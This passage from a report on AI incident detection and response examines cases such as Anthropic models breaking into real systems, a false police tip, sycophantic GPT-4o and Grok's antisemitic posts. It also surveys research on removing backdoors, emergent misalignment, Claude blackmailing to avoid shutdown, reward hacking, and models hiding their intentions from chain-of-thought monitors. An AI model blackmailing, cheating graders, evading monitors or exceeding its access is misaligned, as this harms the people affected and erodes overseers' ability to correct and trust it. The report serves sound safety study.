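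According to OpenAI's account of 2 May 2025, some expert testers had warned before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone, and none of them specifically reported sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy either. The results of those tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

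The testers' unease therefore reached the right people, but they did not understand what it meant. OpenAI couldn't have cancelled every release that made a tester uneasy, but holding this update for a few days to find out what was bothering the testers would have been much less disruptive than a public rollback. The company has since said that it will give such concerns more weight.

Grok's failure in July 2025 was more extreme, and xAI ended it sooner. Late on 7 July, an update to the software around the chatbot brought back old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Grok began posting antisemitic messages on the social network X and praised Hitler. By xAI's account, its staff noticed on the morning of 8 July, and the faulty update was active for 16 hours. The company switched off Grok's text replies on X while it looked for the cause.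 It tested individual lines of the instructions and removed the ones responsible.

The fault was in written instructions, not the model's weights, so engineers could find and delete it like a bug in ordinary software. Detection took little effort in either case because users or the public could see all of the faulty output. It would have been harder for both companies if their models had misbehaved in ways that users liked or couldn't see.

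### What the record leaves out

Records of past incidents include only those that somebody detected, so they exaggerate the share of failures that come from the response. Suppose 100 incidents occur. Staff notice 30 of them in time and contain 15, discover another 20 only after the harm is complete, and never learn of the remaining 50. The record will contain 35 failures, of which 15, or 43%, are failures of response. With the 50 undetected incidents included, there were 85 failures, and the response accounts for 18% of them.

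How each case became known also affects whether detection or response seems to have failed. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching old transcripts, a method that turns up incidents monitoring missed at the time. Tumbler Ridge became public because a tragedy followed a warning, so it looked like a failure of response from the beginning. A company that detects an incident and stops it within minutes may never tell anyone, so the record probably omits many cases in which both worked.

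Public databases inherit these problems. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents based on news reports. Its entry on Anthropic's break-ins, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September and places them between April and July, but eight days later Anthropic disclosed the one from January. News reports can also get the cause wrong. Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to say that the models had not escaped from their test environment, because someone had left it connected to the internet.

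Random audits of old transcripts could correct part of this bias. If reviewers read a random sample carefully, they can estimate how many incidents the monitors missed, including kinds nobody had thought to look for. This works well for common problems, since a fault that occurs in one transcript in 100 will almost certainly turn up in a sample of 1,000.

Rare incidents are much harder to find this way. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs. A random sample of 1% of those runs would have had only a 6% chance of including any of them, and reviewers would have had to read about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance. Anthropic's earlier practice of checking a sample could easily have missed all six, even if reviewers had judged every run correctly.

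A targeted search does better with rare incidents, but only those it is designed to find. For its September follow-up, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. The review found the four known break-ins again and nothing else as serious. The false police tip was more than seven weeks old by then, but Anthropic did not discover it until later that month. Anthropic considers the tip less severe than the break-ins, so the result still holds, but what a search finds depends on what it counts as an incident.

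Reviewers could check such a search by reading a random sample of the transcripts that the first scan rejected. If they read 10,000 and found no incidents, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 rejected transcripts contained one. That rate would still allow up to about 140,000 incidents among the 472 million rejected transcripts, so the audit would rule out a widespread problem but not a rare catastrophic one.

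Reading more transcripts would not close every gap. Reviewers can't audit records a company has deleted, or the activity of a model that someone has downloaded and runs privately. An AI reviewer may accept the same false story that fooled the original monitor, as happened when Anthropic tested its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript. An agent may also have falsified part of the record. Transcripts seldom show what happened afterwards in the outside world, so nobody reading the Philadelphia run could have known whether a detective had acted on the tip.

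An audit can show that staff missed an incident, but not how they would have responded to an alert at the time. OpenAI received such an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. Anthropic might have done the same if it had received one in April, before any developer had publicly admitted to a break-in of this kind.

### The cases side by side

Detection took longer than response in all of Anthropic's incidents, sometimes a hundred or more times as long if response includes only the time needed to stop the tests. This is more notable because cases missing from the record would mostly be further failures of detection. But these incidents came from one company's searches of its own files, which mainly find incidents that were detected late. Counting cases also gives a tip caught by a spam filter the same weight as a mass shooting. By far the worst harm in the table followed a warning that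 OpenAI had received and read, though it is uncertain whether a report to the police would have prevented it.

Once the people in charge understood that a model was misbehaving, they usually stopped the immediate activity within hours or a few days. Most failures of response came earlier, when reviewers dismissed a flag, testers could not say what was bothering them, or a company decided that a threat was not serious enough to report. In these cases, better judgement about the warnings would have helped more than faster ways to shut models down.

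In the table, detection delay is the time from when the fault began until the developer discovered it. The last column gives the stage where better performance would probably have prevented the most harm.

| Case | Detection delay | Response delay | Stage that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic break-in of January 2026 | About 7 months | None for stopping the tests, which Anthropic had already paused | Detection |
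| Anthropic break-ins from April 2026 | Up to about 3 months | Same day to stop the tests, 4 days to notify victims | Detection |
| False police tip | 72 days | 9 days to tell the police | Detection |
| Flawed training environments | Unknown, but monitors had flagged them | Unknown; they stayed in training after the flags | Recognition |
| Tumbler Ridge account | Unknown; OpenAI flagged it in June 2025 | Account banned the same month, police not told in the 8 months before the shooting | Recognition or decision (disputed) |
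| German wiki | Unknown, at most about 2 months | Apparently a quick stop, but no public confirmation until September | Notification |
| GPT-4o update | About 3 days, after unease among testers before release | Hours for a partial fix, 2 days for the full rollback | Recognition, before release |
| Grok update | Overnight | The rest of the 16 hours | Prevention |
| Hugging Face breach, July phase | 11 days 12 hours | 5 hours 34 minutes to the first stopped runs | Decision in June, detection in July |

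## Experiments on repairing a model

After containing an incident, a developer has to decide whether the model can go back into use, which depends on whether anyone can remove the fault. xAI deleted the faulty lines in Grok's instructions, but engineers can't simply delete a fault in the weights. They can train the model further, edit the weights directly or restore an earlier checkpoint, and then test whether the behaviour has gone. The tests cover only situations that somebody thought of, so a repair can look complete while the fault remains in cases nobody tested.

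### Planted behaviours

The best-known evidence that repair can fail comes from *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models backdoors, harmful behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. They then applied standard safety training methods. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which summarises the experiments, reports that none of these methods removed the backdoors. Adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke the bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them, instead taught the models to hide the behaviour better.

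In April 2024 Anthropic reported that simple probes of internal activity could detect when a model with planted faults was about to misbehave. At that point the faults seemed easier to detect than to remove, as we would expect if response capacity limits safety. But the researchers had planted the faults themselves and knew what to look for.

Removal has since improved, especially for developers who know something about the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) found that a single direction in a model's internal activity can represent a backdoor, which researchers can then try to subtract. Subtracting it outright also made the models less safe, because it overlaps with the directions that make a model refuse harmful requests. The NEEDLE method therefore edits the weights layer by layer while protecting refusals. In tests on six attacks and two model families, it left fewer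 working backdoors than the alternatives, with little loss of ability.

Someone who downloads a model usually doesn't know the trigger, or whether there is one. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested an indirect method for this case. In one example, an agent with access to banking tools transfers money whenever it sees an internet address in a certain range. The defender, unaware of this, plants a second backdoor with their own trigger and then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the first backdoor will disappear too.

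Planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original ones in 115 experiments. After the second step, the original attack worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 tests, although it had worked almost every time when first installed. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of a repaired model, even though its answers were normal. It is unclear whether later training could revive the attack from such traces.

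Attackers can make repair harder by planting several backdoors in the same model. When a model had two to four, the first step erased only 36% of them, though training away one known backdoor still removed 52 of 60 others.

These results are much better than those of 2024, but they come from one small model, and the backdoors weren't designed to survive further training. Huang and colleagues could confirm that the repair had worked only because they knew the original triggers. A real defender, who wouldn't know them, would see a model that behaved normally both before and after the repair.

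### Broad misalignment from narrow training

Some faults are far easier to remove. If developers train a model on a narrow set of bad examples, it may start to misbehave in unrelated ways, a problem researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, when a user needed money quickly, a version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice told them to rob a bank.

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repaired a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code cut its misalignment score from more than 10% to 0.1%, or one ambiguous answer. The same amount of training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, cut the score to 0.5%.

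On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became rarer, but some did not fully return to normal. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on unrelated data therefore seems to stop the fault from spreading to other topics but to leave more of the original fault in place. Wang and colleagues warn that light retraining won't necessarily fix other kinds of misalignment.

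*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions why such repairs work so fast. In its experiments too, a few good examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once, but this effect depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could repeatedly push the models into misalignment and back out. This suggests that a quick repair may not last if the developer keeps training, though it doesn't contradict the OpenAI measurements, which used a different model.

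In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for misalignment that remains after such repairs. They asked the model the usual test questions, such as how to make a quick buck, but told it to format its answers as Python code, a format that resembles the bad training data.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers, standard test | Misaligned answers, code format |
|---|---|---|
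| GPT-4o, insecure code and then 10,000 good examples | About 0.1% or less | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o, a mixture with 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, a mixture with 20% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |

The first row describes a repair after the fact, and it worked well. Only 0.4% of answers were still misaligned, though the original GPT-4o gave none. The other two rows are more worrying because they are closer to ordinary training, in which some bad examples are mixed in with many good ones. The good examples made the standard test miss the fault, but much of it remained.

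The cue can be innocent. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was harmless recipes for other dishes. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and never when the user was bored on a road trip. A developer who didn't know about the fish recipes would be unlikely to test the model with questions about fishing.

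Looking inside the model may help with faults of this kind. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature, which they call a toxic persona, that became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the standard tests detected nothing. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, turned such features down in misaligned open models and brought them back close to their normal rates of misbehaviour. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) blocked features of this type during training. This protected the model for one pass through the bad data, but the misalignment returned when training went on for longer.

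### Repairs to real products

Anthropic has also had to repair a fault that nobody planted. In fictional scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to fix this. The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three kinds of scenario, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

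| Further training | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 3% |
| The same kind of examples, almost three times as much text | About 1% |
| Advice to users about the users' own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The last method needed only 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the method above it. It also did best in a separate, broader audit. The audit matters because training on examples that resembled the test could reduce the test score without fixing much else. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such examples, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Kutasov and colleagues call training on the test risky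 because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

Anthropic noticed the blackmail while it was still training Claude 4, which it released in May 2025. Opus 4.5, the first model to benefit from the full set of repairs, came out in November. The long gap fits the idea that repair is slower than detection, although Anthropic was also building a new model in that time, not only fixing an old one. The repair was also incomplete, since later Claude models broke into real companies' systems in 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment that severe.

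Anthropic studied one possible source of such behaviour in November 2025. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training, which researchers call reward hacking, also became misaligned in other ways. According to Dubiński and colleagues, ordinary safety training afterwards left the misalignment in place in some contexts. Inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating is allowed, reduced it substantially. The purpose is to let the model learn to cheat without learning to break rules in general.

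Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation on a simpler fault by training GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, with an instruction to do so. When the wrong answers came from GPT-4.1 itself, which is closer to how Anthropic uses the method, the repaired model misbehaved on other topics in 11.6% of its answers when given the original instruction, and never when given similar or opposite instructions. When the wrong answers came from another model, the rate with the original instruction was 21.6%. A fault that needs one specific instruction is less dangerous than one that can appear anywhere, but in another experiment even an instruction with the opposite meaning brought the fault back.

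Golechha, Black and Bloom of Britain's AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment with open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that most of the models learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. One model framed a colleague in 65% of the tests that offered the chance but interfered with a monitor in only 4%, so a developer who ran only the monitor test would have seen little to repair.

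*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 flawed environments. The researchers report that it misbehaved in pursuit of a high score but seemed aligned when there was no obvious grader. They found it very hard to tell from ordinary tests that the model was misaligned.

A repair is even harder to judge when models recognise tests, as those in OpenAI and Apollo Research's scheming experiments of September 2025 seemed to. If the models take covert actions less often after training, they may have improved, or they may only be behaving better under observation.

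But repair is becoming fast and cheap for faults that are easy to measure. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an AI agent that reduced faults such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five AI agents try to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For up to 48 hours, the agents proposed training methods, tried them and built on each other's results.

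For all ten faults, the best method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen, and it worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven faults for which experienced researchers had also proposed repairs, the agents surpassed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is unfair to the humans, who could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Still, at about $4 an hour per agent, a full run costs less than $1,000 in model use, plus the computing for training.

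If this holds for larger models, a shortage of staff will no longer be the main limit on fixing well-understood faults, but the developer will still need good tests. When Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise for a single test instead of several, the repair did not carry over to other situations.

### Repairs that weaken the monitor

A developer can damage its own monitoring while fixing a model. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, and an obvious fix is to penalise the model when that text reveals bad intentions. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that such penalties can teach a model to hide its intentions while it keeps misbehaving.

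But the developer then relies on the same monitor to decide whether to lift containment. Suppose a repair has a 60% chance of removing a fault, and the monitor would catch 90% of the faults that survive. If the monitor finds nothing, the chance that the fault is gone rises to about 94%. But if the repair has taught the model to evade the monitor, so that it catches only 10% of surviving faults, a clean result raises the chance to only about 63%. The developer may not know which figure applies. Response therefore depends on reliable detection even after the first alert, and training against the monitor weakens both detection and response.

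OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors given only a model's actions and final answers did far worse than monitors given its reasoning.

Developers can also train on the reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward signal. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, smaller error had affected Opus 4.6, and Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its processes then. The exposure makes these models' reasoning weaker evidence of good behaviour, though it doesn't prove that they learned to hide anything.

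A model's reasoning can become misleading even when nobody penalises the reasoning itself. Golechha and colleagues trained models with a common penalty for drifting too far from their original version. Some of these models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Models trained without this penalty discussed the cheating more openly.

Developers may be able to partly repair models whose reasoning has become compressed or evasive. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes further training that restored useful signals in such models by making their reasoning more informative about what they will do. The method doesn't use feedback from any monitor, so it is less likely to train a model to produce reasoning that satisfies one. The improvement still needs to be tested under later training and under renewed pressure to evade a monitor.

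A simpler precaution is to keep some tests and monitors out of training. When Anthropic added a new monitor to its training environments in August 2026, it modified the monitor to avoid rewarding the model for evading it.

### Going back three days

Anthropic avoided these difficulties in February 2026 by discarding the faulty training. During reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview, staff saw the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from three days earlier, changed the environments that had taught these habits and resumed training.

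Restoring the earlier model had a large advantage over retraining, because the restored model had not yet learned the behaviour. Nobody had to find the fault in the weights or check whether a repair had merely hidden it. The restoration set the work back by three days of training, plus the time to fix the environments. Anthropic hasn't said how much money it cost.

A rollback discards all the training done after the fault began, so it loses this little work only when detection is fast. Anthropic did not detect a tendency to cheat in Claude Sonnet 3.7 until late in training, when going back to a clean checkpoint could have lost far more work. OpenAI's position in 2026 was worse because the agents' message board predated the training of its main research model, so only a checkpoint from before that training was certain to be free of the board's influence.

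Rollback also helps only with faults that somebody has noticed. The run that Anthropic rolled back in February was apparently among those whose chains of thought were leaking into the reward. Returning to an earlier checkpoint would not have fixed that error.

The month-long freeze in April dealt with the causes more broadly, but it was more disruptive because it held up every team that built training environments. Staff repaired old environments and rebuilt the underlying software, and every repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could return to training.

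This still left work to do. After the incidents it disclosed in July, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks to build the new monitor, and some were still waiting for manual review at the end of August. The company suspects that its spring work prevented worse incidents. It has some evidence, since its released models behaved much better in simulations than the model it had trained on 80 flawed environments. That comparison shows the danger of leaving many flawed environments in training, but it doesn't measure how much the freeze achieved.

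### Faults that pass to other models

A rollback fixes only the copies that a developer can find, as OpenAI learned from the checkpoint it overlooked in July. A fault can also pass to models that aren't copies. Developers often use distillation, which means training one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In 2025 researchers discovered that a student can pick up its teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits, and named this subliminal learning. For example, when a teacher instructed to prefer owls writes sequences of numbers, a student trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too.

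Harmful traits can spread in the same way. Anthropic's summary of the original finding is that even well-behaved reasoning from a misaligned model can make a student model misaligned. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that backdoors and learned skills can also pass to students. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), removing suspicious examples from the data is not enough, because the examples carry the trait without mentioning it.

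According to the same review, researchers do not see the effect when the teacher and student come from different base models. A faulty Claude model is therefore more dangerous to later Claude models than to a rival's models. But a developer that discovers a fault may still need to check every related model that learned from the faulty model's output, so slow detection delays the repair and makes it larger.

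*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and Fan, 2026) describes a defence that would reduce the work of repairing a model. It limits how far a student model can move towards a known trait during training, which cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy. More than a fifth of the effect remained, and the developer has to know which trait to block.

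Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) developed a method that works without knowing the hidden trait in advance, described in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. They compared how a student's weights changed after training on several different datasets from the same teacher. The hidden trait pushes the weights in the same direction every time, while the changes needed for each task vary between datasets. Researchers can amplify the shared direction to see what the trait is, or remove it. This could help with detection and repair, but they tested it on preferences for animals, which are much simpler than a hidden plan to misbehave.

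### Unlearning and released weights

Sometimes the fault is information a model has learned, such as how to make a weapon. Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular information while keeping the rest. It can seem to work on the standard tests because the model stops answering the relevant questions. But *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites studies in which models produced the supposedly forgotten information when researchers rephrased the question or translated it into another language.

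*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that a small amount of training on related data can quickly restore knowledge that a model has unlearned. It cites a study that found existing unlearning methods no more robust than ordinary safety training, because both mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it. With one popular method, even small changes to the weights can reverse the unlearning.

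Newer methods try to make unlearning last. Some simulate an attacker during unlearning, repeatedly looking for the small change in the weights that would best restore the knowledge and then training the model to withstand it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that existing methods mainly alter the strongest patterns in a model's internal activity, which retraining easily restores. Altering weaker patterns instead left significantly less for an attacker to recover. Developers can also prepare for removal before training. In July 2026 Anthropic described a way to confine dangerous knowledge to separate modules that developers can switch off.

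How much the fragility matters depends on who can change the weights. A user who reaches a model only through its developer's website can't retrain it, so the main risks to the repair are clever questions and the developer's own later training. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can undo the repair. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have trained thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

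A developer also can't recall weights that it has released. OpenAI was able to roll back the sycophantic GPT-4o, but it could not do the same if it found a similar fault in its open model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Hosting sites can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers a significant barrier for casual misusers, but existing copies remain. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but can't make anyone install it. Companies that have built products on the old version inherit its faults, and the developer may not know who they are.

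But open weights do help research on repair. Huang and colleagues could plant and remove backdoors, and Vetter and colleagues could adjust internal features, because they had full access to the models. Outsiders may therefore find a fix that the original developer missed, but it protects only people who switch to the repaired model.

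## Plans, exercises and laws, and how effort is divided

Repairing a model can take months, so a developer also needs a way to restrict it or switch it off in the meantime. Researchers were writing plans for this almost three years before the Hugging Face breach, but there is much less evidence that anyone has practised them. The law mostly requires companies to report incidents, not to show that they could stop one.

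### Plans on paper

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts a four-stage process from cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. It lists five ways a company can restrict a model after release: block particular users, limit how often people use it, disable some features, forbid some uses, or withdraw it altogether.

In one of their invented cases, a company lets customers send its model more prompts per hour, and hostile groups use the higher limit to run agents that destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. Approving them beforehand makes it easier to decide to restore the limit, because staff don't have to weigh stopping the attack against cutting off an ambulance service.

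The framework applies only to models that the developer still controls, and it is based on practice in other industries rather than on any test with an AI company. O'Brien and colleagues found very little public work on what to do after release. They also thought the focus on assessing risks before release was justified, since safety engineers prefer to remove hazards at the design stage.

A year later, Tech Policy Press (2024) judged that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI still lacked clear, detailed plans for incidents after release. Anthropic, for example, promised in its policy to develop incident procedures but gave no details. This assessment was based on public documents, and the companies may have had better plans in private.

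In a study of preparedness for loss of control over AI, Somani and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, found that companies' safety policies had no common approach to escalating a risk. They recommended predefined escalation protocols, regular training exercises and containment that is "rapid and flexible". They were just as critical of detection, which relies on developers' own tests and monitoring with little independent checking. Readers can verify the gaps in existing policies, but we have only expert judgement on whether firewalls and similar tools would hold against a system that was actively resisting, because nobody has observed such an event on a large scale.

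Gruetzemacher sorts catastrophic losses of control by whether people could recover from them. If regaining control would be impossible, only preparation helps, such as giving power stations physical shutdown controls that no software can override. If it would be possible but extremely costly, the right response depends on whether the AI system is working against people.

Some losses of control would be accidental, for instance if many AI systems reacted to one another too fast for anyone to intervene. For these, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that are easy to reset, like the rules that halt share trading when prices collapse. Against a hostile system, people would instead escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. The scheme has three classes of containment:

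| Class | Examples of containment | Disruption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, isolating a system | At most about one data centre |
| 1 | Shutting down groups of data centres or parts of the network | Serious disruption of infrastructure |
| 2 | Emergency shutdown of power and production | Loss of food, water and medical supplies, probably affecting billions of people |

OpenAI's July 2026 response and the other responses to AI incidents described so far would all belong in Class 0, so they provide little evidence about whether Class 1 or 2 responses would work. Gruetzemacher expects a sudden jump between the classes, because an incident too big for one data centre would probably involve many cooperating systems or scattered copies, and shutting down two or three data centres would not end it.

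The scheme is conceptual. It borrows from nuclear strategy, stock markets and power grids, and uses no incident data or expert survey. It leaves out detection on the grounds that a response should work even when detection and verification are poor. This is hard to reconcile with Class 2, which Gruetzemacher says requires extremely confident verification.

A short calculation shows why. Let p be the probability that an incident is real, L the harm a response would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the response. Acting is worthwhile if p·L is greater than C, which means

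p > C/L.

If pausing a test costs $10,000 and could prevent a $10 million breach, staff should pause it even if they think the chance of a real problem is only 0.2%. But if shutting down the power grid would do a third as much harm as the incident, leaders need to be more than 33% sure that the incident is real. Poor detection therefore matters more as the response becomes more costly or harmful.

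### China's four phases

China has built AI into its existing emergency system. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compared Chinese regulations and standards with Western laws and company policies. China's emergency law has four phases. Authorities first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for signs of one and issue warnings, then respond and rescue people, and finally restore what was damaged. In February 2025, the national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI services and set out ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

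The guidelines are advisory, and Zhang and colleagues think much of the technical work of carrying them out remains. Their main proposal is for China to require developers to adopt frontier safety policies, which state in advance what safeguards a company will add when its models reach certain dangerous abilities. These policies mostly belong to the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues compare the policies to building codes that prevent fires, and say they are less interested in fire escapes. They also suggest measures for the response phase, including agreements with outside experts who could help in an emergency and with cloud providers that could cut off a model's access to hardware.

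Chinese regulators have also had to respond to a real case involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread quickly through companies and local governments in early 2026. They restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, and the national cybersecurity response team warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or essential data. The restrictions were a useful test of authority, but banning software from government offices is much easier than stopping an agent that has already copied itself elsewhere.

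Voluntary policies can also change when they become inconvenient. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, saying that one company could not solve the problem alone. Eight of the 20 companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety policies had not done so.

### Exercises

In December 2025, 36 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society met in London to discuss serious AI incidents. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises the points that gained notable support, though not necessarily consensus. One was that "response capacity exists on paper only". Many organisations have plans but haven't tested them, and staff may never have trained on them or have forgotten the training. In aviation and nuclear power, by contrast, exercises are mandatory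 and routine.

The same experts thought that incidents are detected too late, mainly through journalists, social media and lawsuits. Their meeting is therefore evidence that response is weak, but not that it is weaker than detection.

Few organisations have published results from exercises with AI scenarios. The US cybersecurity agency CISA held two in 2024, where officials and companies talked through invented attacks involving AI. It then published a guide to sharing information about AI-related attacks, but the guide is not an account of what went wrong in the exercises. AI companies have published little about drills in which staff try to stop one of their own models.

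The closest substitute is a walkthrough by Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases, mostly real incidents. For each case, they asked whether the criteria would have triggered escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They also changed details of the cases to see when the answer would change. Five cases qualified for escalation, two qualified for a lower-level alert, and three required no international action.

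The criteria worked well for sudden, severe incidents in which AI played an obvious part, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign, but badly for harm that accumulates. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual fake images of people per hour, and each image on its own counted as moderately serious at most. The case qualified only after Gomez and colleagues assessed the images as a group. Even then, it did not reach the required severity in any single category of harm on their written scale, so their own judgement seems to have decided the result.

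Escalation rules are also hard to write for harm that never stops. About 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule that required escalation for any such harm would always be triggered. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for unusual changes instead, as banks do with fraud losses. A rise from 0.07% to 0.10% would mean more than 200,000 additional people a week, which could justify an investigation even if nobody could trace it to a single incident.

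Some failures came from missing information. A developer may know that someone has stolen a model's weights but never see what the thief does with them. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, add that some state influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems and came to light only through intelligence agencies and journalists. Better escalation rules would not have helped, because the developers had nothing to escalate.

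The walkthrough tested only recognition and the decision to escalate. The researchers assessed criteria they had written themselves, nobody worked under time pressure, and nobody had to stop anything. The hospital trials suggest that this leaves out an important risk, since staff at Dandenong knew the criteria for calling the emergency team and still didn't call. A better exercise would send an unannounced alert at night and record how long staff took to understand it, get permission and stop the agents.

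### Duties to report

Most of the new legal duties concern reporting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to large developers of advanced models. The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The table draws on Booth, Gomez and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues.

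| Law or code | Threshold | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | For the broadest category, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nearly the same as in California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A serious incident, which in most categories means that harm has already happened | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches |

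The Hugging Face breach did not kill or injure anyone, and nothing suggests it caused damage close to $1 billion. As Booth reports, OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose it under the state laws. In any case, New York's law had not yet taken effect in July 2026.

California's law has narrower triggers too, but they fit the incident poorly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or damage. According to Gomez and colleagues, only one trigger applies without confirmed harm, and it covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer.

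Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, wrote that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure of the breach. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker final text. A lower threshold is workable. The EU's rules for computer failures at financial firms, which Gomez and colleagues recommend as a model, include thresholds of 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses. Mowshowitz estimates that the computing used in OpenAI's initial investigation cost $7 million, far above the €100,000 threshold.

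A low threshold could also give regulators so many minor reports that they overlook serious ones, much as the reviewers in the queue model fell behind.

Reporting deadlines generally start when a company learns of an incident, so they cannot make the company detect it sooner. OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach about a day after connecting the two investigations, so a 72-hour rule would have changed little. Such a rule could have made more difference to the false police tip, which Anthropic reported nine days after discovering it, but no current threshold comes close to covering that case. Reporting may benefit other companies most, as when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search.

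### Duties to be able to act

Laws contain much less about a company's ability to stop its models. California and New York require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. In California, the framework must cover how the company will respond to critical safety incidents, but the company decides what that plan contains. Fines can reach $1 million in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. These amounts are small compared with the cost of delaying a major model.

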